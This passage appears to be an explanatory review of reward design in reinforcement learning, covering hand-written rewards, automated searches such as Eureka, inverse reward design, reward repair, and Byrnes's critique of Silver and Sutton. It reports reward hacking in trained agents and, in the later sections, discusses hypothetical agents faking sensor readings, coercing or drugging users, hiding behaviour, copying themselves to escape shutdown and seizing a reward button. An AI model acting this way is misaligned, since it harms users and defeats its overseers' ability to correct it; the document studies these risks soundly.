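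Missing terms are particularly hard to notice, because neither the reward nor the score shows that they are missing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch that did well on the benchmark's standard reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The researchers also examined the standard rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids. Nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the available reward, and the two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't only a result of training, they wrote two policies by hand. These earned similar scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

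### Robots that walk anyway

Engineers have an obvious answer to the critics, which is that robots trained on hand-made sums work. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking controllers for two models of humanoid robot in simulation, on a single graphics card, and ran them on the real machines. They wrote the reward by hand and kept it to fewer than ten terms, where earlier designs often had more than twenty. It contains

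- rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate
- a reward for lifting the feet to a suitable height
- a reward for every step without a fall
- penalties for straying from a default pose, for crossing or twisting the feet, for leaning, and for jerky commands.

The episode ends if anything other than a foot touches the ground, and the penalties grow during training as the robot learns to stay up longer.

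Many of these terms describe how to walk, which Knox and colleagues warn against in their first check. A reward can evidently fail that check and still produce a useful robot. Seo and colleagues also used almost the same terms for both robots and for three learning algorithms, which is evidence against the idea that every hand-made reward suits only one learner. However, one of the three algorithms struggled when the simulator pushed the robot hard and often.

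Longer sums can work too. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a four-legged robot on more than a dozen terms, with weights from 0.00002 to 10, and tested it in the real world. The smallest weight is for a penalty on the square of the force on each foot. Squaring a force of 100 newtons gives 10,000, so the penalty still deducts 0.2 per step.

However, mistakes in a reward for walking are easy to find and fix. Anyone can see when a robot falls over or drags its feet, and with training runs of 15 minutes, engineers can correct a bad reward many times in a day. But this process relies partly on the engineers' own sense of good walking, which never fully gets into the reward. It would be much harder to see that a car is slightly too willing to risk a collision, and much more expensive to find out by testing. The learning curves that Seo and colleagues report don't show whether the reward captures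 what the engineers want, because they plot the reward for matching the commanded speed, which is itself one of the terms the robot trained on. The robots therefore show that a person who watches closely can get good behaviour from a hand-made sum, but not that the sum fully specifies what the person wants. A stronger learner may exploit mistakes in the sum that a weaker one missed.

### Checking a reward before training

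Some of these mistakes would be cheaper to find if designers could test a reward without training an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task compares several recorded runs and says which are better. Software then calculates the return of each run and checks whether the returns put the runs in the same order. If there are no ties, the score is

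(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and it can be calculated without a correct reward to compare against. In tasks that never end, potential-based shaping doesn't change the score as long as the runs being compared start in the same way.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a car that earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They also include a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

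In their user study, 11 practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs of Hungry Thirsty, then chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the score, and was 95% with a chart of the disagreements. Participants also found the work less demanding with this help. But the "expert" ranking came directly from the task metric, so the study assumed an expert who never makes mistakes.

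The score also weights every pair equally, so the car's preference for dangerous gambles lowers it no more than a disagreement about two equally harmless drives. And it covers only the runs that somebody thought to include. At γ = 0.995, the arm's reward would get a perfect score if all the runs showed the arm placing the cube or knocking it over. A single long run of hovering would expose the problem, but the designer would have to suspect hovering to include it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, which should reveal some unexpected behaviour.

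Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials when the designers had seen the score, and in 20% when they hadn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the averages are uncertain because each group had only five or six people. Even with the score, the designers changed their weights an average of 44 times.

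## Searching for the combination or inferring it from people

Some researchers would have the designer supply the simple rewards but leave the weights to a computer, which would either search for the combination that works best or infer it from what people write and prefer.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues set out the search version of this idea in 2009. The designer chooses a learning agent, a set R of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a task metric F. To test a candidate r, a program picks an environment at random, lets the agent learn from r for a whole lifetime, and applies F to the complete history h of what happened. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average score:

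r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

Here E[F(h)] is the average of F over environments and lifetimes. If R includes the task metric itself as a reward, r* can't score lower than that reward, as Singh and colleagues point out, but it may score higher.

They tested this on the original version of Hungry Thirsty, the game that Booth and colleagues later gave to their 30 participants. The agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with internal walls, and the food and water were in two randomly chosen corners. The task metric counted the steps without hunger. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and this one did best:

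| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1 | 0.5 |

The task metric does not measure thirst, but this reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best reward without a thirst term had some penalty of this kind, and scores peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

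A penalty of 0.04 is too small to outweigh the reward for eating. In the lucky trip from the earlier example, the agent takes nine steps to the food, eats for ten steps and takes nine steps back while thirsty. It now earns 9 × (−0.01) + 10 × 0.5 + 9 × (−0.05), or about 4.5. If it stays at the water for all 28 steps, it loses 0.28.

An agent that could foresee every consequence of its actions would not need the penalty, because it would know that it must drink in order to eat. A learner has to discover this within a limited lifetime. If only eating is rewarded, drinking brings no reward until the agent has walked to the food and eaten, and the learner has to pass the value of eating back through its estimates for the whole route. With the penalty, a drink raises the next reward from −0.05 to −0.01.

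The negative rewards probably help as well. The agent's estimates start near zero, so an action that has brought a negative reward looks worse than one it hasn't tried, and so the agent keeps exploring. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why rewards that gave exactly zero for hunger did very poorly.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. Food appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. A box is half open only just after the agent opens it, so this reward encourages opening boxes. The agent spent the first half of its life practising on empty boxes and was ready to eat when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

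The best reward in these experiments is best for one particular learner. Booth and colleagues treated a reward that suits only one set-up as overfitted, but in the optimal reward problem the aim is to suit the learner. The search averages over environments, so the reward is less likely to depend on where the food happens to be, but anyone who changes the agent may have to search again.

Searching also takes a lot of computation. The boxes experiment tested 54,000 rewards in 200 environments, or nearly 11 million lifetimes, and the researchers repeated this for several learning settings. This was possible only because the grids were tiny.

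### Language models that write and revise rewards

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used a language model to decide which rewards were worth trying. Their system works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. Software trains a policy on each one and scores it with the task metric.
3. The software takes the best reward and records how the task metric and each term of that reward changed during training.
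4. GPT-4 reads these figures and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times for each task, so one task could take 400 training runs.

The third step matters because the task metric can show that a reward failed but not why. For example, if one term barely changes during training, its scale may be wrong, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues left out the figures for separate terms, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 rewards did better than one round of 32.

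Eureka's final rewards did at least as well as expert-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Ma and colleagues used learning settings that suited the experts' rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of choosing its rewards, over hundreds of runs, by the same task metric used in the comparison.

Ma and colleagues also started Eureka's search from the experts' rewards on several tasks. On every task, this beat both the experts' rewards and what Eureka achieved without them, even where the expert's reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. If so, it makes sense to let designers choose the variables and leave the combination to a search.

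A high score doesn't show that every term makes sense. In one example that Ma and colleagues print, GPT-4 adds a penalty for turning an object too fast. At speeds above 0.5, the penalty is

0.2 × e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

This penalty is almost 0.2 just above the limit but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so a robot hand can avoid most of it by turning the object faster. A search that ranks rewards by the task metric will keep a term like this as long as the trained policy scores well.

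The task metric can also be too narrow. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka on a simulated humanoid that had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The reward Eureka found led the humanoid to throw the package, which still counted as a success under the task metric.

Their own system uses a model that can interpret video. It splits the instruction into subtasks, scores video of each policy on every subtask and describes what went wrong. This feedback is used to revise the next round of rewards. On four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. However, another language model judged how well they followed the instructions, so part of the improvement may reflect what such models tend to rate highly.

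People can give this kind of feedback instead. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new policy ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one Eureka had found using the task metric.

### A model that learns to write formulas

In Eureka, GPT-4 learns from the rewards it tries only through what the software puts in the next prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the model that proposes the rewards. They also narrow its task to writing short arithmetic formulas over a fixed list of primitives, which a model with half a billion parameters can do.

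Each formula becomes the reward for training a second language model on the actual task. The second model's success rate on a held-back set of tasks is the reward for the first model. Formulas that beat the others in their batch become more likely in the next batch.

For tasks that take many steps, the researchers supplied four primitives. The first, g₁, is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The other three, g₂, g₃ and g₄, are the average scores from a rule-based check of the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is

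reward = g₁ + g₂ × (g₃/2) − g₄/3

A successful attempt with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. With step scores between 0 and 1, any success earns at least 0.67 under this formula and any failure at most 0.5. But the model doesn't have to write formulas that put success first. Some of its proposals gave success a negative weight, and it had to learn from the results to avoid them.

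Cheng and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and ScienceWorld, which covers school science experiments. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Equal average of the primitives | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
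| Best earlier method, with a hand-designed reward | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| One learned formula | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| A new learned formula for each phase of training | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

The equal average and the learned formulas use the same primitives, so the large difference in their results on new kinds of household task comes from how they combine those primitives. The 98.2% in ScienceWorld is less impressive given that the same method reached only 31.3% on new kinds of task.

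In mathematics, training on an equal average of the primitives lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.1% to 54.9%, while the learned formulas raised it to 60.5% or 60.9%. The primitives rewarded a correct answer, an answer in the required box, labels such as "Step 1", and the correct answer appearing anywhere in the text. Under the equal average, a wrong answer in the box with step labels earns half the maximum reward.

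The researchers also compared ways of searching on GSM8K, a set of easier problems. With the same primitives and number of trials, the trained proposer led to an accuracy of 79.2%, against 77.2% for GPT-4o with feedback in its prompt and 76.5% for random formulas. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 75.8%. The trained proposer's gain of 3.4 points over that baseline is small for a search that took 64 training runs. The method seems most useful where success is too rare to learn from on its own.

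The search can also cope with some bad primitives. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the primitive for boxed answers, the model learned to give it a negative weight, which corrected the error. Removing any one of the three extra primitives lowered performance by at most 1.3 points.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

All of these searches need a test to score the trained policy, and often nobody can write a good one. Another approach is to infer the combination from people. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer has written as evidence about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer who has only dirt and grass in mind programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

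The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they are thinking of. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, M̃ the training environment and w a guess at the weights the designer really wants. The probability of the guess is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- P(w) is how plausible the guess was before anyone saw the written reward.
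- φ̃ lists how much of each feature, such as grass or dirt, the robot meets on average when it follows the written reward in the training environment. The product w·φ̃ is therefore how good that behaviour is if the guess is right.
- β is how reliable the designer is assumed to be.
- Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a guess gains nothing by making all behaviour look good.

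The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for any reward. The weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero. The written reward provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes nine steps. Three weights for lava are equally likely:

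| True weight of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 1 |
| **Average** | **5** | **1** |
| **Worst case** | **−5** | **1** |

A robot that maximises its average reward still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar square containing a pot of gold.

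In simulation, a robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design worked less well because the designer's reward was no longer a weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made it harder to infer what the designer wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

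*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, explains that the inference requires knowing which rewards the designer could have chosen from and how the robot would behave under each. The inference also relies on the written reward working well in the training environment, but more than half of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed when food and water were far apart. If a reward makes an arm hover during training and the designer doesn't notice, inverse reward design will treat hovering as something the designer wants.

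The model of the designer is also very simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer's mistakes are random, though they note that real ones may be systematic. The habit of grading single steps, which Booth and colleagues later found in most of their participants, is one such systematic mistake.

### One environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same kind of inference to make the designer's work easier. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and it has to work only there. The software then multiplies the evidence:

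P(w | all the written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) × …

Each factor is the probability that a designer who wanted w would write the given reward for the given environment. If one room contains a vase and another contains a person, the reward for the first room shows how to weigh speed against avoiding the vase, and the reward for the second shows how to weigh speed against avoiding the person. The combined weights have to account for both trade-offs.

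Ratner and colleagues tested this on 30 people with a grid of different terrains and on 60 people with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move around a table, a vase and a person, and participants used sliders to set four weights. Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants found it easier. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is how much true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

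Part of the advantage came from dividing the problem. When the researchers applied the same inference to a single reward for all the environments, that reward improved but still did worse than the separate ones. Dividing helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one.

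These results probably overstate how much the method would help in practice, because the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, and they had only to find weights that produced it. A real designer also has to work out what the right behaviour is, and dividing the task may not make that easier.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, allow for written rewards that fail badly even in training. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

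repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that gives a number for each step. In every round, the software trains a policy on the repaired reward. A person then compares its runs with runs of a reference policy, such as an earlier controller, and the software updates g to fit the answers. It uses a standard model of preferences, in which R_A and R_B are the returns of two runs:

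P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

With γ at 0.995, the arm earns 20 for hovering near a cube and 10 for placing it. If someone prefers the run that places the cube, the probability of that answer under the written reward was only about 0.00005. Either lowering the return for hovering by 12 or raising the return for placing by 12 increases the probability to 0.88, so the comparison doesn't show which return was wrong.

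Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues settle this by assuming that written rewards usually score bad behaviour too highly. They add two penalties to the training of g. The first keeps g close to zero for both runs when the written reward ranks a pair correctly. The second applies when the ranking is wrong and keeps g close to zero for the run the person preferred, so g mainly changes the reward of the other run. In the example, the arm loses reward for hovering. Both penalties fade over successive rounds in case the assumption is wrong.

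The researchers tested the method on four tasks whose written rewards have known flaws:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Set restrictions in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
| Give insulin to a patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
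| Control self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join |
| Water tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered if they look wet from the sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

Over three training runs per task, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative by the end, including learning a whole reward from comparisons and learning a correction without the two penalties. The final policies also beat the reference policy on all four tasks, so the reference doesn't have to be good as long as it is different enough to reveal what is wrong with the reward. The method even did well on the insulin task, where the written reward is too harsh on good treatment because that treatment costs more.

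However, software, not people, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. Real people may be less consistent when they compare long runs, such as the 5,760 steps of the insulin task. When the researchers trained new policies for longer on the repaired rewards, results held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task.

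### From objectives to weights

The methods so far start with primitives or a reward that somebody has already chosen. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* starts earlier, with what the designer wants. The designer lists objectives for the task and asks why each one matters until they reach a basic objective. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both lead to "minimise cost", which the designer can measure as the price of the trip in dollars.

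The next step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others and assigns each measurement a cost. An outcome is covered if the reward measures it directly or if all its causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the set of measurements with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about. If collisions are the only cause of repair bills, a reward that measures collisions doesn't need a term for repairs. This would avoid the double counting that Knox and colleagues warned about.

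Finally, the software finds the weights by asking about imaginary trips. Suppose the only terms are time and money, and someone prefers a trip that is ten minutes shorter but costs $5 more. A minute must be worth more than 50 cents to them, so the software can discard every pair of weights that implies less. If each answer halves the remaining range, ten questions narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. With n terms, the number of questions grows roughly as n times the logarithm of the precision required.

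The framework is presented without experiments, and its guarantees assume that a weighted sum is adequate, that the designer knows the causal links and that the answers are consistent. A single careless answer could make the software permanently discard the correct weights. Measurement also remains difficult. For example, peak acceleration, a suggested measure of collisions, would hardly register a car hitting a pedestrian at walking pace.

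### Where the ingredients and the judgement come from

Each of these methods takes some decisions away from the designer and depends on others:

| Method | Source of the ingredients | What settles the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Search in Hungry Thirsty | Conditions the researchers chose | Task metric, for one kind of learner |
| Eureka | Variables in the simulator's code | Task metric, or comments from people |
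| Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning | A fixed list of primitives | Success on held-back tasks |
| Inverse reward design | A fixed list of features | A written reward and a model of the designer |
| Divide-and-conquer design | A fixed list of features | One written reward per environment and the same kind of model |
| Preference-Based Reward Repair | A written reward, plus whatever the network can detect | People's comparisons with a reference policy |
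| The 2026 framework | The designer's stated objectives | People's answers about imaginary outcomes |

A good way of combining primitives can discount a useless one or reverse one that points the wrong way, but it can't make up for a missing measurement. If no primitive records how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, no formula over the primitives can limit the force. Eureka could add a term for it if the simulator exposes the force and the task metric or a person's comments reflect the harm.

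Preference-Based Reward Repair is more flexible, because its network can learn to lower the reward for anything that appears in the steps people compare. But this makes the reward harder to check. An engineer can read a formula with four primitives and notice that it rewards step labels, whereas the network's correction is spread over thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning.

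## The dispute over real-world signals and innate drives

No formula can make up for a missing measurement, but an agent connected to the everyday world could measure far more than a simulated arm can. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that such an agent could build a reward for almost any goal from these measurements. David Silver developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied within weeks. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that for a very capable agent these measurements are the wrong things to build a reward from, however well the agent combines them.

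### A reward assembled for each user

Developers often train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment, such as exam results or the strength of a new material. A person's report also counts if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, but an expert's opinion based only on reading the recipe doesn't.

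A single fixed reward signal would not produce a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user types "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

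This gives two levels of optimisation. Silver and Sutton offer no formula, but in the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁·heart + w₂·sleep + w₃·steps

- At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the current weights.
- At the upper level, software looks for the weights whose policy gets the best feedback from the user.

Suppose the reward at first depends mostly on steps, and the agent sends the user out walking late at night. The step count rises, but the user gets tired and complains. The upper level then raises the weight on sleep, and the agent learns to suggest a walk at lunchtime.

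This structure resembles the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, with the user's feedback as the task metric. But Singh and colleagues scored each agent from outside, after its lifetime ended. Here the weights change while the agent is working, and the agent can influence the person whose feedback changes them.

Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, but they see a safety benefit in a reward that can change. In a thought experiment they cite, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They argue that a reward function that responded to signs of human concern would change before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other, and add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver makes the same argument about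 human distress and says that getting this right will take an enormous amount of research.

### When every weighting is dangerous

Byrnes agrees that powerful agents will probably learn from experience, but he objects to the choice of rewards. He imagines a system with 100 signals that keeps adjusting 100 weights. He calls the space of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" if every setting of the weights would reward dangerous behaviour in an agent that plans well. In that case, a better way of choosing among the settings can't help.

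The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but Byrnes supports the premise with examples rather than a proof. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or increase the hours of sleep by drugging the user. It could also force the user to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An agent with a long-term goal of teaching someone Spanish could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

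Some made-up scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, help to show what the premise requires:

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | User's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach the user well | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fake the sensor readings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake the readings and coerce the user | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward covers only the three sensors, faking scores higher than coaching under any positive weights, because its reading is higher on each one. A negative weight rewards faking a low reading instead. Adding the user's feedback to the sum can put coaching ahead of faking alone. With a weight of 2 on feedback and 1 on each sensor, coaching scores 3.5 and faking scores 3. But faking with coercion scores 5, and no positive weights can put it below coaching.

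A single plan like this is enough to make Byrnes's premise true. Independent signals make such a plan harder to carry out because the agent has to control all of them at once, so the premise is a prediction about how capable agents will become. The premise is weak for a fitness app and much stronger for an agent that can run companies.

In Silver and Sutton's design, feedback sets the weights and need not be a term in the sum, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent plans to maximise its current reward, it has a reason to hide anything that would lead the user to change that reward. If it instead plans for the reward it will have after the change, it has a reason to steer the user towards weights that are easy to satisfy. Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that the feedback itself could be the agent's overall objective. Byrnes replies that the agent could then do best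 by forcing people to approve or altering them so that they do.

A shorter horizon might help more. Suppose the agent needs 30 days, with no reward, to gain control of the three sensors. After that it earns 3 a day, where coaching would have earned 1.9 a day from the start. With a discount factor of γ per day, taking control pays only if

γ³⁰ × 3 > 1.9, so γ > 0.985

which is a horizon of about 66 days. An agent with a horizon of a week would simply coach, but it would also ignore any benefit to the user's health that takes months to appear. Byrnes accepts that goals such as "improve my fitness over the next hour" could reduce the danger. His complaint is that they give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He points out that another group at DeepMind, which works on a training method called MONA, treats effective strategies that people don't understand as a hazard. Silver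 and Sutton count them as an advantage.

Byrnes thinks language models mostly seem friendly because they learned by predicting human text and so picked up human habits. An agent that learns almost entirely from reward has no such starting point. It can learn what people want without caring about it, much as someone can learn where to buy ice cream by seeing a stranger queue for it, without wanting any. His argument is therefore strongest for the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton describe and weaker for a language model with some reinforcement learning added, though he thinks such models behave more callously as the share of reinforcement learning grows.

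### Whether repair keeps working

Silver and Sutton's safety argument relies on people noticing a bad reward and correcting it. Byrnes agrees that this works today. Developers train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Popov and colleagues did much the same with the arm that flipped its brick.

Byrnes expects the method to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its developers as another obstacle. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to switch it off might hide what it is doing or copy itself to another computer. Clumsy early attempts at deception could serve as a warning, but Byrnes suspects that developers would train away the visible signs and believe they had solved the problem.

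For this to happen, an agent must have an unwanted goal, understand how its developers would react, and be able to act before they do. Readers who commented on the essay doubted that agents would reach that point. One argued that agents that game their rewards will be bad at their jobs, for example by writing papers that look good but contain mistakes. Companies would therefore have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything dangerous.

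Byrnes answered that a reward button could be enough for a company. Someone tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has arrived and passed careful checks. The agent learns to do real work, even though its goal is to have the button pressed. This works until the agent can seize the button. Byrnes doesn't think it would produce reliable research on AI safety, because people may press the button for a convincing but wrong argument. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

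Another commenter pointed out that a young agent that tried to coerce people would fail and get negative feedback, so it might learn early not to try. Byrnes compared this to expecting the chess program AlphaZero never to sacrifice its queen because it had once learned that losing the queen is bad. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AlphaZero could try sacrifices in millions of games against itself, whereas an agent that fails to coerce its user may not get a second chance. But the agent might be able to rehearse, since Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with a model of the world that predicts, among other things, what the user will say next.

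A third commenter suggested that a supporter of Silver might say developers will have time to solve the problem before any agent can do irreversible harm. Byrnes doesn't say how capable an agent would have to be before repair stopped working, and he admits that the length of the path to such agents is unknown. This uncertainty makes his prediction hard to test, but it also means that developers who rely on repair can't tell how long it will keep working. If an agent learned to hide its behaviour, they would see fewer problems than before.

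### What Silver and Sutton have said since

Sutton replied on X to the essay. In a talk that Byrnes criticises, he had asked whether people's worries about AIs that don't yet exist reflect anything about the AIs themselves. Byrnes objects that the preprint is full of predictions about agents that don't yet exist. Sutton has kept to his position. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he said that the fear is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it". This claim about people's motives doesn't settle whether a strong planner would manipulate its feedback.

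Silver has left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026. According to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he plans to train agents in simulations, where developers can watch how the agents treat others, including less intelligent agents. This test, which the preprint did not propose, could catch some bad rewards before an agent reaches the real world.

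Good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, however. In a discussion of a later essay, *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes warned that an agent might feel compassion for other AIs but remain indifferent to people. Sutton's view that the world is far more complex than any simulator is another reason for doubt. It is part of why Oak Lab, which he co-founded, aims to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Training in simulation also weakens one of the preprint's safety arguments. Silver and Sutton wrote that the time needed to collect real-world experience may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself, but simulated experience can be collected much faster.

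### Whether an agent comes to want its reward

Byrnes's examples all describe behaviour that would earn a lot of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that knowing what would earn reward isn't enough to predict what an agent will try to do. During training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. This shapes the agent's habits but need not make reward the agent's goal.

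Suppose the fitness agent has spent a year earning reward by encouraging its user to walk. The user's walking and the tracker's count have always risen together, so training has strengthened habits that serve both. The agent has never put the tracker on a paint shaker to raise the count, so it has never been rewarded for that. Whether it would choose to do so depends on whether it has learned to value the walking or the count, and the reward function alone doesn't determine which.

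If Turner is right, Silver and Sutton can't assume that new weights will give an agent a new goal. The weights change which actions training strengthens from then on, but old habits may persist. Their persistence could be dangerous if the habits are bad, or useful if the new weights are badly chosen. Turner's argument also weakens Byrnes's case, because a list of loopholes in a reward function doesn't show that an agent will look for them.

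Byrnes accepts much of this. He expects agents to want what has tended to come just before reward, rather than the reward signal itself. He also stresses that an agent judges a new plan by its value function, which reflects past experience. Similarly, many people avoid addictive drugs that they would find highly rewarding, because their present values count against trying them. Likewise, an agent that wants someone to press a button may not want to short-circuit the wire behind it.

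But he thinks that learning will usually close the gap. An agent that explores widely and never stops learning will come across loopholes, and once it has used one, its values will shift to favour that loophole. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone, such as rewriting the reward function, and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. He adds that an agent callous out of habit is as dangerous as one callous for the sake of reward. That is true, but Turner's argument also allows for agents with good early habits that avoid loopholes as people avoid drugs. Neither essay settles the empirical question of how often training would produce such an agent.

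### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, because some people are both very capable and kind. He believes their brains learn from built-in rewards, such as relief from pain, food when they are hungry and the approval of others. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls for research into how these innate drives lead to compassion. He says nobody, himself included, yet has a reward function that would produce compassion in a powerful AI.

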